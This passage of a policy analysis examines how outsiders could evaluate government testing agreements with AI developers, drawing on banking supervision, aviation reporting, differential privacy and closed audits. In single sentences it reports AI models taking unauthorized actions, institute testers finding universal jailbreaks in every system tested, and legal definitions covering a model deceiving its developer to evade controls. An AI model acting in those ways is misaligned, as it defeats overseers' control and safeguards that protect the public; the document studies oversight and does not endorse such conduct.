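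Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Agarwal and colleagues also reported that banks with relatively lenient state supervisors were more likely to get into severe difficulty later, which suggests that some of the better ratings were wrong. Others may have been accurate, because banks could have fixed their problems between a federal downgrade and the next state examination.

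The researchers also tested explanations for the difference. State officials seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the two sides differed in staff and money. The evidence did not support the theory that state officials were lenient with banks in the hope of getting jobs there. Other researchers still use the same timetable. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026), a set of presentation slides, treats the choice of examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis as nearly random for banks already on a rotation.

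However, outsiders without access to the secret ratings could not have done this study, even though the rules were public. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks when the association of state supervisors sent them comments on a draft (CSBS 2012). The Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison, and the results made the federal side look better. The legal timetable limits how far such a connection could bias the results, but an evaluator of an AI agreement should not have a similar connection.

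CAISI and UK AISI could create a similar comparison by taking turns testing each developer's models on a fixed timetable. If one of them consistently found fewer problems at the same companies, that would be a reason to examine its methods. Such a pattern would take much longer to establish than in banking, because a bank changes little in a year, while a developer's next model is a different product with different weaknesses. There were also about 5,000 state-chartered banks under federal examination when American Banker wrote about the paper, whereas only five developers have announced agreements with CAISI.

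#### What happened when regulators had to publish

In 1989, Congress began requiring American bank regulators to publish their enforcement orders, which tell a bank to correct unsafe or unlawful practices. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared regulators' behaviour before and after the change.

Once regulators had to publish their orders, they issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that the public could observe. The orders also became longer and more complex, and they contained more boilerplate.

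The obvious alternative explanation is the savings-and-loan crisis, in which many American lenders failed during the same period. More failing banks would lead to more orders whether or not anyone published them. *Observing Enforcement* considers this and other possible causes. Its most useful evidence is that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. The crisis and the new law affected the whole country, but publicity would matter most where more people read the news. Those counties may have differed in other ways, though, such as having richer depositors or larger banks.

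Another difficulty is that regulators did not publish these orders before 1989. An earlier draft, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, describes a new sampling technique to identify the unpublished orders. If the technique missed many of them, part of the apparent increase after 1989 could reflect better records. Anyone who compares AI agreements before and after publication will have the same problem.

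In a 2020 draft, Kleymenova and Tomy estimated that a bank under an order was 36% to 45% more likely to fail after 1989, when orders were published, than when they were secret, as depositors withdrew their money. Banks under published orders also failed nearly nine months earlier, according to Chicago Booth's research digest *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*. Closing a hopeless bank early can save money, but a bank that could have recovered might fail because its customers panicked.

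These findings illustrate Prat's argument about experts who work in public. Officials who rely more on what the public can see may make less use of what only they know. But officials who had to publish also acted sooner, and supervisors often act too late. The banking evidence suggests that if the American government published its decisions under the Voluntary AI Framework, it would decide faster but produce less informative documents. AI developers face a smaller risk of panic than banks do, because their customers may change supplier but have no deposits to withdraw.

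### Why the comparison is weak for AI

Between the first testing agreements in 2024 and the later ones in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not. Comparing the two groups would be somewhat like the chemical industry comparison, but five developers are too few for reliable conclusions, however good the data.

Suppose researchers measured how many days each of five developers spent fixing safety problems before a typical release. The two early signers spent 9 and 8 days, and the other three spent 5, 4 and 3. The early signers averaged 8.5 days, which is 4.5 more than the others' average of 4.

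To judge whether chance could produce this result, the researchers could use an exact permutation test. If the agreements had no effect, the five numbers would have been the same whoever had signed early. The researchers therefore work out what the difference would have been for every possible pair of early signers. The number of ways to choose two developers from five is

5! / (2! × 3!) = 10.

The p-value is the share of these ten pairings that give a difference at least as large as the real one. In the example, the real pairing gives a difference of 4.5 days and the next largest is 2 days, so only the real pairing qualifies and the p-value is 0.10. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. This study could not meet that threshold however long the early signers spent on repairs, because the real pairing always counts as one of the ten,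 which makes 0.10 the lowest possible p-value.

With two early signers among seven developers, there would be 21 possible pairs of signers, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, just under 0.05. Measuring more models from each developer would make each developer's average more reliable but would not lower that minimum, because a company signs an agreement for all its models, which also share its staff, budget and policies. Treating ten models from one company as ten independent cases would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

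The test also assumes that any two developers were equally likely to sign first. But OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores on the 2023 commitments. Although the scores date from after the two companies signed the testing agreements, those agreements account for only one of the 30 points. The two may well have been more careful than the other developers before they signed.

#### No one left to compare

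Even this weak comparison ended in May 2026, when the other three developers signed. By then, CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An evaluator who found a change in either company's conduct that summer would not know whether to attribute it to the new terms or the original ones.

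Meta is not among the five, but it is a poor comparison because it attended the White House briefing on the framework and signed the September accord. Smaller developers were less involved in these arrangements, but they also make less capable models and have less to test.

Comparing the same developers before and after signing is no easier, because so much else happened in 2026. The executive order, the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic and the administration's request that OpenAI limit its next release all came in June. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on that release before Anthropic withdrew its models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that in July the government began to require approval of the lists of partners who would get new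 models early, although an official maintained that participation was voluntary. Any of these events, or developers' own worries about more powerful models, could have led to a slower or more cautious release that summer.

Governments could have learned more if they had drawn lots to decide when each developer joined. With five developers joining one at a time, there would have been 120 possible orders, so a p-value could in principle have fallen below 0.01. It is too late to do this with the original agreements, but officials could still introduce a new clause, such as a longer minimum testing period, for one randomly chosen developer at a time. They could keep the clause confidential as long as they published the timetable.

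### When the United States asked to test first

Outsiders can sometimes see a single change in who gets access to a model. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed the models. Politico's sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that the official justified it as a way to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Since the British government had no reason to welcome the request,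 this confirmation is fairly strong evidence that the request was made.

Public statements also make it possible to follow what happened to British access.

| Model | Did UK AISI have access before release? | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Yes | A British minister, June 16, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The director of UK AISI, September 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | The director of UK AISI and Anthropic, September 2026 |

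The minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organizations with early access to the two Anthropic models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations".

The request is a plausible cause, and Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to be following it. But the request was to wait for an American review, while Anthropic said that only American organizations could have the model. The approved list of early partners might have excluded the British institute even without a separate request. Anthropic also had reason to be careful about foreign access, because the government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

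British access to Astra is consistent with the report. American officials also reviewed the model, and OpenAI could have given it to them first and still given it to the British before release. Outsiders would need to know when each government received the model to tell who got it first, and neither government has published the date.

The policy's start date is also unclear. The American official told Politico that it had applied to "every new frontier model", whereas Bloomberg described a change of policy. If the official was right, British testers had been waiting behind American ones for some time, and comparing access before and after September 24 would not show the change.

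The policy may not have lasted long. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and would let American developers share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of this, but the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters' questions.

A reversal lets evaluators test the competing explanations. If Anthropic gave British testers its next restricted model before release, that would support the view that the request had kept them out. If Anthropic continued to limit such models to American organizations, the partner list or the company's own caution would become a better explanation. One or two models could not prove either, but the evidence would be easy to collect, since Parliament can ask the institute which models it received and when.

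None of this can show whether Anthropic broke a promise to the British government by withholding Mythos 5.1, because the access terms are not public and may not have included such a promise.

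## What pooled and anonymised results can show

Outsiders find it hard to follow individual companies partly because governments release so little about each one. An agency may be more willing to publish an aggregate, a figure or lesson pooled over several developers or models so that readers cannot trace it to any one of them. Pooling can protect companies and still inform the public, but it works much better with thousands of contributors than with five.

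### Britain's pooled reports

The British AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is an early example, describing how the institute worked in its first year. It is mostly about method and gives no results for individual models, but it contains some figures that an evaluator of agreements can use.

The institute planned to test in stages, starting with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including quality checks and the write-up. A worrying result would lead to another one to two weeks of manual work, such as inventing new attacks. A large jump in capability would lead to intensive attacks by experts and sometimes to trials with human volunteers, which can take several weeks. If "several" means at least three, a model that needed every stage would take at least five weeks, which is longer than the maximum of 30 days allowed by the American executive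 order.

This comparison, which outsiders can make without reading any agreement, gives them a reason to doubt that 30 days is enough for the most worrying models. It isn't conclusive, because the institute called its stages a work in progress, American testers may work differently, and testers in a hurry could run the stages at the same time.

The institute also listed what outside testers need from a developer, including a version of the model without the training to refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and access to fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose). In December 2025, the AI Security Institute acknowledged in an appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers often had no access to fine-tuning. Either its arrangements with developers often don't provide for this access, or some developers are not giving what they agreed to give. Readers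 can't tell which explanation is right or which developers are involved, but they know that testers often lack something they had asked for.

#### What the Trends Report pooled

The AI Security Institute had mainly shared its results inside government and with AI companies before it published its Trends Report, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report pooled two years of tests on more than 30 systems, in subjects such as hacking, biology and how easily attackers can get past safeguards. The institute did not label models or companies because it wanted to illustrate general trends, not compare developers.

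Readers can check only part of this. Some charts use public data, such as the SWE-bench set of software problems, and anyone can repeat those tests on a released model. The institute has also published some of its testing software. But it wrote its own biology and chemistry questions and keeps them private, and it withholds details of its most sensitive tests. In some cases it tested a model before release or with different safeguards from the public version, so even someone with the questions could not repeat the test.

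Many of the charts show only the best result so far. Such a line can never fall, and leaves out every model that did worse than an earlier one. This is reasonable for tracking what AI can do, since one very capable model is enough to create a risk. It would be a poor way to judge safeguards, because the public most needs to know about the worst-protected models.

The anonymity causes a more serious problem in the chart on safeguards, which compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for Model A, meaning an attack that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Model B took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Without knowing who made the models, readers can't tell whether one company greatly improved its safeguards in six months or the chart may only show that one company is more careful than another.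 The second explanation is plausible, because the AI Security Institute also reports large differences between companies' recent models. To judge whether testing had improved safeguards, an evaluator would need to know at least whether the same company made both models.

Removing names does not always hide identities, either. The charts place models by their public release dates, so readers can try to guess which model is which. The text next to the Model B result also mentions safeguards made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Pooling does not hide the jailbreak results, because the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. Anyone who learns that it tested a particular system's safeguards also learns that it broke them.

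The AI Security Institute does name models in other publications. In 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also compared open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute can therefore name models for at least some results, including unflattering ones like the unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It may need anonymity more for its comparisons of safeguards, because if a chart named the model that an expert broke in ten minutes, criminals would know which model to try first.

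#### A large number of vulnerabilities

On March 27, 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute's testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release (Hansard). Pooled statements of this kind are the most relevant to whether the agreements have an effect, because they connect testing to a change in a product.

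Narayan's statement is also hard to use because he didn't say how many vulnerabilities the companies had addressed, how many they hadn't, or how serious they were. Twenty repairs would be impressive if testers had found 22 problems, but alarming if they had found 200. "Addressed" could mean anything from a full repair to a filter that stops one version of an attack. The companies might also have found some of the problems themselves.

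The minister's statement and the finding that experts broke every system can both be true. A company can block each attack that testers report and still release a model that a new attack can break. Testing would then have made attacks harder but not impossible. The comparison of Model A and Model B suggests roughly this, if one company made both.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also states that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make deployment decisions, again without counts. Companies' documents are a little more specific. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI.

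### CAISI's count and its missing reports

The main American aggregate is CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST did not define "evaluation" when it announced the figure, so 40 evaluations could mean 40 models, or ten models tested in four subjects each. NIST also did not break the figure down by developer, by year, or by whether testing came before or after release.

The figure of 40 shows that CAISI was doing substantial work, but not how often its staff found serious problems or whether developers fixed them.

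A month later the public lost most of its other information about this work. The Wall Street Journal first reported the change on June 9, in an article also available as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the June executive order. They said the White House had also instructed CAISI to take down its May announcement, the source of the figure of more than 40 evaluations. CAISI was still testing models internally.

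These claims depend on anonymous sources, and the White House spokeswoman the newspaper quoted neither confirmed nor denied them. Later evidence is stronger for the halt in reports than for the reason given. Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped the reports in June, and two of its sources said testing continued as before. The halt was still in force in November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre. No public document shows who ordered it or how long it was to last. If it was meant to end when officials finished the framework, it had overrun by three months by November.

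At least one member of Congress objected quickly. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Republican Senator Budd of North Carolina asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers.

The CAISI reports Budd cites are about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has no testing agreement with CAISI. Such reports can show how good CAISI's methods are, but not how its agreements work. More relevant are the joint results that the American and British institutes published in late 2024 for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. But these two models are a small part of more than 40 evaluations, and both predate the current agreements.

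The developers' documents list no CAISI findings, which is also ambiguous. CAISI may have found nothing new, or its findings may be classified. Altman said OpenAI made many changes to GPT-5.6 during the American review, so other agencies may have asked for them, or OpenAI may have chosen not to list them. A pooled count of repairs by agency would settle this without describing any vulnerability.

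### How much a partial record can show

Suppose CAISI had completed 40 evaluations and published six, five of which found a serious flaw. (These numbers are invented.) Concluding that about five in six models have serious flaws would assume that the 34 unpublished evaluations are like the six published ones.

Without that assumption, an evaluator can only work out the two extremes. If none of the 34 found a flaw, the true share is 5/40, or 12.5%. If all of them did, it is 39/40, or 97.5%. In general, if an agency completes N evaluations and publishes n of them, and k of those found a flaw, then

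k/N ≤ true share ≤ (k + N − n)/N.

Economists call these worst-case bounds. Charles Manski is the one best known for developing them. The gap between the bounds is always (N − n)/N, the share of evaluations left unpublished. Here it is 85 percentage points. To reduce it to 20 points, the agency would have to publish 32 of the 40 evaluations.

An evaluator can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but must justify each one. If officials prefer to publish embarrassing results about foreign models, flaws are probably rarer among the unpublished evaluations, so the true share is at most the 5/6 (83%) found in the six published reports. If officials prefer to spare their partners, flaws are probably more common among the unpublished evaluations, so the true share is at least 83%.

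Officials could avoid that dispute by drawing the six at random. The evaluator could then be 95% confident that the true share was between 40% and 97.5%. That range is wide, but it rules out flaws being rare. It would be far better for the agency to publish the overall count as well. If it stated that 33 of its 40 evaluations had found a serious flaw, readers would know the exact share without the agency having to release another report.

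### When a total identifies a company

Totals can reveal too much when few companies contribute to them. Suppose an agency announces that four of the five developers with agreements complied with their terms. A member of the public with no other information would give each developer a 20% chance of being the one that failed. Each developer that complied can rule itself out and would give each of the other four a 25% chance. The developer that failed, if it knows it failed, can work out that all its competitors complied.

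Public statements make this worse. If three developers truthfully announce that they complied, only two could have failed. The other compliant developer then has a strong reason to announce its compliance too, which identifies the one that failed even though the agency kept its promise not to name anyone.

Totals that change over time can also identify a company. If an agency reports that two of two developers complied one year and two of three the next, after one developer joined, readers can infer that the new one did not comply, provided the original two have not changed their behaviour. This could easily happen with CAISI's agreements, because NIST announces when developers join. Until May 2026 only two developers had agreements, so either could have subtracted its own result from any total to learn the other's.

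Cryptographic methods can let companies calculate a total without revealing their individual answers, but they do not solve this problem, because here the total itself reveals the answer.

### Protecting companies with random noise

Statistical agencies often protect people by changing published figures slightly at random. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a precise guarantee: if one company's answer changes from "complied" to "did not comply", the probability of any particular published result can change by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72. The agency chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection.

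For a count of how many companies complied, one company can change the total by at most 1. The agency can therefore meet the guarantee by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε. The probability that the noise moves the count by more than t in either direction is

e^(−εt).

When ε is 1, this probability is 5% for a t of about 3, so the published count is within about 3 of the truth 95% of the time. An error of 3 would hardly matter in a survey of 1,000 companies. With five companies, the true total must be between 0 and 5, and an error of 3 is more than half that range.

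The noisy count still contains some information. Suppose a reader initially thinks all six totals are equally likely, and the agency publishes 4.2. The reader should then assign a 47% chance to exactly four companies having complied, 26% to all five, 17% to three, and 10% to two or fewer. The reader has learned that most companies probably complied, but not whether all of them did, which is usually what people want to know.

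The agency could add less noise, but that would protect companies less. Suppose an observer already thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular developer failed.

| ε | Error in the count, 95% of the time | Highest the observer's 20% suspicion could rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 | 40% |
| 3 | Up to 1 | 83% |

With five companies, no setting of ε makes the count both accurate and safe to publish. Publishing every year makes the problem worse. If a developer behaves the same way for five years and the agency publishes a count with ε at 1 each year, the developer is only as well protected as it would be by a single count with ε at 5.

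Counting evaluations instead of companies can require more noise, although an error of 3 would matter less in a total of 40. One developer might account for eight of the 40 evaluations, and all eight contain information about its conduct. To give that developer the same protection as before, the agency would need eight times as much noise, with errors of up to 24.

With a group this small, an agency would do better to decide openly which facts it will let people infer. Many facts about testing agreements, such as how many days testers had, may not need this kind of protection.

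### California's yearly summaries

From January 1, 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Developers must report such incidents to the office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on the reports made by employees the law protects.

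These summaries will have one advantage over NIST's count, which is that the law defines what is in them. A critical safety incident can be harm from a catastrophic risk, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It can also be a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. (Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.)

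The definition of an incident is narrow, so the first summaries may contain very few. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers but injured nobody, the break-in might not qualify. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to notice or report incidents, or that everything that went wrong fell outside the definition. If there are only one or two incidents, readers may be able to identify the developers despite the anonymisation, because AI companies have already disclosed some cyberattacks that involved their models. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

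SB 53 also requires large developers to send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries would interest an evaluator more than the incident count because they cover risks that have not yet caused harm. However, the law does not require the office to pool them in its yearly report.

The summaries will be only indirectly useful for evaluating federal testing agreements, because they will cover incidents rather than the results of government tests. If developers with federal agreements had many incidents in a year, that would be a reason to ask what the testers had missed, but an anonymized report would not show which developers were involved.

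### Why pooling works in aviation

American aviation has the best-known system for learning from anonymous reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

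The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in descriptions of things that went wrong. NASA's analysts can call the sender with questions before they remove the details that would identify anyone. The FAA will generally not penalise people who broke a rule by accident if they reported it within ten days.

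The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. That volume makes individual pilots hard to identify and lets analysts find patterns that no airline would notice alone, such as a chart that misleads crews at several companies. Analysts can then warn the FAA and the industry without naming anyone.

Even this many reports cannot show how common a problem is. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and NASA warns users not to infer from the database how often something happens. A thousand reports of the same mistake prove that it happens, but if the number rises to two thousand, the mistake may have become more common or pilots may only have become more willing to report it. In the terms of the earlier example, k is large but N is unknown. The reports also can't show whether a particular airline follows the rules, because NASA removes the information needed to find out.

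An AI version could collect reports from individual testers and engineers instead of from companies. This would increase the number of possible contributors from five to perhaps thousands, and would be a good way to learn about recurring problems, such as developers handing over models too late or testers lacking the right tools. But a detailed description of a new model's behaviour may identify its developer even if the report doesn't name it, whereas a description of a confusing chart does not identify an airline. The reporting system would also need something like the FAA's promise not to punish reporters, which an employer's or agency's secrecy rules might make hard to offer.

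Aviation's approach would leave out the total number of tests, though, which is the most important information for judging whether testing agreements work. There are few frontier models, and the agencies know exactly which ones they have tested, so they can count every test instead of relying on voluntary reports.

### What an evaluable AI aggregate would contain

An agency could make its pooled results much more useful by including six kinds of figures, none of which requires publishing a test question or describing a vulnerability.

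| Field | What the agency would publish | What it would let readers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Denominators | The number of developers, models and evaluations, including tests that staff started but did not finish | Whether a count of flaws or repairs is large or small |
| Refusals | How often a developer declined to provide a model, a version without safeguards, or a tool such as fine-tuning | Whether voluntary access reaches what testers want to examine |
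| Time allowed | The shortest, median and longest number of days testers had before release | Whether testers could have done more than quick automated tests |
| Findings | The number of evaluations that found a serious flaw, with a public definition of "serious" | How often testing finds something that matters |
| Fixes | The number of those models that the developer repaired before release, and how many repairs the testers checked | Whether findings lead to changes |
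| Releases despite findings | The number of models that the developer released with a serious flaw it had not repaired | Whether the agreement has any influence when it is inconvenient |

For example, suppose an agency reported (these figures are also invented) that it had evaluated 40 models and found serious flaws in 33. Developers repaired 22 before release, released eight without repairing the flaw, and had not yet released three. Readers could work out that of the 30 released models in which the agency had found serious flaws, eight, or 27%, came out with a serious flaw that the developer knew about. They could also follow this percentage from year to year. That would be much better evidence than "a large number", although it would not show how many of the 22 repairs the developers would have made without the government's help.

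The agency should fix its definitions before it sees the results. Otherwise it could make the figures look better by deciding afterwards that a flaw was not serious. The British AI Safety Institute says its staff already do something similar for individual tests, writing down their methods and the kinds of claims they expect to make before they get access to a model. The agency could publish its definitions at the start of the year and the figures at the end.

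With so few developers, people could still guess identities from some of these figures. The most sensitive would be the number of models released despite flaws found in testing, especially if it were one or two. Delaying publication would give the developer time to repair the flaw but would not spare it embarrassment. That may be acceptable, since a developer that knowingly releases a model with a serious flaw has a weaker claim to anonymity than one that only took part in a test.

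Readers would also have to trust the agency to count each flaw in the right category. They could check that 22, eight and three make 33, but they would need access to the individual test reports to check that a particular flaw belonged among the 22.

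## What reviewers with access to the secret material have achieved

Governments have allowed closed reviews of surveillance powers, medicine prices and vaccine contracts, and the reviewers answered questions that nobody without access could have answered. In AI, outside reviewers have mostly worked with the companies, so they have not examined what governments do under the testing agreements.

### David Anderson and the bulk surveillance powers

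In 2016 the British government asked Parliament to approve four "bulk powers" for its intelligence agencies, MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (signals intelligence). The powers covered intercepting communications, acquiring records of who contacted whom, hacking equipment, and keeping large sets of personal data. The agencies would use them to collect large amounts of data, much of it unconnected to anyone they were investigating.

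After pressure from the opposition and campaigners, the government appointed David Anderson, a barrister who was already the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The Home Secretary set his terms of reference in consultation with the opposition. The agencies had to give him all the access he needed, and the prime minister had the final say on publication.

Anderson chose his own team, but he had about two months and the necessary security clearance takes about six, so he could recruit only people who already had it. He picked a former technology director of GCHQ, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency, and a barrister who had challenged secret evidence on behalf of suspects.

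According to Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), his team examined about 60 case studies along with the underlying intelligence reports, and read internal documents in which the agencies discussed how useful the powers were. The team also questioned about 85 officials, asking among other things whether another method would have produced the same result. By early July the agencies had spent more than 2,200 staff hours on the review.

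The team also tested critics' arguments by putting them to the agencies, which critics without clearance cannot do. William Binney, a former technical director at the American NSA, had argued that bulk collection buries analysts in data. After questioning GCHQ about how it filters data, Anderson concluded that its methods were not counter-productive, but he agreed with Binney that intelligence work is more effective when agencies reduce the volume of data quickly.

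Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the powers. He found a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for bulk hacking, because the agencies had not yet used it and could offer only hypothetical examples. He also recommended a panel of independent technical experts to advise on changing technology and on how the agencies could intrude less on privacy.

David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote that his *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) had no redactions and no confidential annex. Officials had checked the text for security and asked for what he called relatively minor changes, but he wrote that nobody had pressed him to change his views. At his request, the agencies acknowledged for the first time that they had two scientific advisory councils.

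His previous report shows how much a closed reviewer may have to leave out. While writing it in 2015, he knew that MI5 and GCHQ were acquiring communications records in bulk, but he could not mention it because the government had not yet admitted it. Readers had no way to notice the omission. So if a closed review of an AI agreement doesn't mention a practice, that is only weak evidence that the practice doesn't exist.

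#### What Anderson left unchecked

Anderson's terms of reference excluded the questions of whether the powers were proportionate and whether their safeguards were adequate. Liberty (2016), a British civil liberties organisation, objected that he had also left out the most important question, whether the powers were necessary. A minister had written on June 6 that the review would address this, but the terms of reference published the next day did not include the word "necessary". Anderson did consider alternatives to the powers, but he assessed the powers' "utility" and avoided ruling on whether they were "necessary". Liberty pointed out that almost any surveillance power has some utility.

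Liberty also criticized the advisers' past careers, the short timetable, and Anderson's decision to have the agencies propose the framework for measuring usefulness. Anderson had asked them to do so because the government's published case lacked a consistent framework.

Liberty's complaint that Anderson ignored an alternative it had proposed is harder to settle. Liberty had suggested that GCHQ filter the traffic on a cable for known targets before storing anything. But Anderson's report describes a GCHQ process that compares traffic with a list of known phone numbers and email addresses in near real time and discards the rest. He wondered whether Liberty really objected to this process. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as "bulk", and readers can follow it because both documents are public.

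The agencies' role in selecting the case studies is a weakness, but it worries me less because Anderson also saw other material.

He acknowledged that he had seen only a small sample of the agencies' work and that alternatives to the powers would certainly be suitable in some circumstances.

### Dutch auditors and secret medicine prices

Medicine price agreements resemble AI testing agreements more closely than surveillance powers do, because both are deals between a government and a company. In the Netherlands, the medicine manufacturers have always insisted on confidentiality.

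The Netherlands Court of Audit is a permanent public body whose board members serve until retirement. It chooses its own subjects and has a legal right to see ministries' records. For *Miracle cure or sticking plaster?* (2020), its auditors examined all 32 price agreements that the health minister concluded from 2012 to 2018. They relied mainly on two kinds of confidential memo, one recording the ministry's target before each negotiation and the other the outcome.

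The auditors also needed a standard for a good price. Where possible, they used the price recommended by the National Health Care Institute, another public body, which usually valued an extra year of life in good health at €80,000. Suppose the current treatment costs €10,000 and a new medicine gives a patient the equivalent of an extra quarter of a year in good health. The highest cost-effective price is then

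€80,000 × 0.25 + €10,000 = €30,000.

Where there was no recommended price, the auditors compared the result with the ministry's own target.

| Medicines | Standard | Agreements | Met | Missed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a recommended price | Recommended price | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Already cost-effective at the asking price | Ministry's target | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Not cost-effective, with no recommended price | Ministry's target | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

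Parliament had been receiving a more flattering figure, the total discount from the manufacturers' asking prices. If an asking price is very high, even a large discount can leave a high price. For the 13 medicines with a recommended price, the 2018 discount was about 45%, but the government's agreements still cost €22 million more that year than the recommended prices would have.

A count of AI evaluations or repaired flaws can mislead in the same way when nobody has defined how much testing is enough. A closed reviewer of the Voluntary AI Framework would have no equivalent of the recommended price to judge the agreement against. The reviewer could compare the agreement with any targets the officials had written down for themselves, but officials can choose easy ones.

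The auditors left several things unchecked. They did not study how the ministry negotiated, or whether hospitals and insurers could have got better prices themselves, so they could not fully determine what effect the negotiations had. The ministry calculated the €22 million figure at the auditors' request. It is a net figure, in which savings on some medicines offset overspending on others. The auditors would have preferred to publish the two totals separately, but feared that readers could then trace individual agreements.

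The reviewers found a good way to use outside experts without sharing more secrets. A research institute analysed the market for each medicine and the strength of the ministry's negotiating position, but never saw the negotiated results. An auditor of an AI agreement could similarly ask specialists how long a thorough cyber test takes without telling them how long officials had to run one.

A national auditor also can't easily tell whether other countries got better terms. cancer.eu's *New EFPN study uncovers hidden medicine price deals are growing fast* (2026) describes European research in which countries reported too inconsistently to compare their deals with their neighbours'. American and British auditors would face this problem if each saw only its own government's agreements with OpenAI.

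### The EU vaccine contracts

The European Commission negotiated COVID-19 vaccine contracts for EU member states. It refused to disclose the agreed terms during the procurement, according to The Brussels Times' *The European Commission improved the procurement of vaccines during the pandemic*.

The EU treaties require the Commission to give the European Court of Auditors, a permanent EU institution, any document it needs. For *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the court's auditors had direct access to Commission databases and examined the vaccine contracts, minutes, emails and internal reports. They also interviewed officials, surveyed the member states' representatives (14 of 27 replied), and compared the EU's performance with that of Britain and the United States.

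The public could not read the contracts in full, but it learned that the Commission had signed 11 of them with eight manufacturers, worth about €71 billion, for up to 4.6 billion doses. The auditors published the average cost per dose ordered, about €15, but not the price in each contract.

They also found that most contracts had no specific provisions for supply disruptions, which left the Commission with limited leverage when deliveries fell short in early 2021. The European Court of Auditors added that none of the eight advance purchase agreements gave the EU priority access to vaccines, unlike the British and American agreements. Later contracts had stronger terms, including penalties to support timely delivery.

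This is the clearest example of a closed review answering the design question. Observers could see that deliveries were late, but only someone who had read the contracts could tell whether a manufacturer had broken a promise or the Commission had never obtained one. An auditor who read the Voluntary AI Framework could also look for missing clauses, such as a minimum testing period or a procedure for when a developer refuses to repair a flaw.

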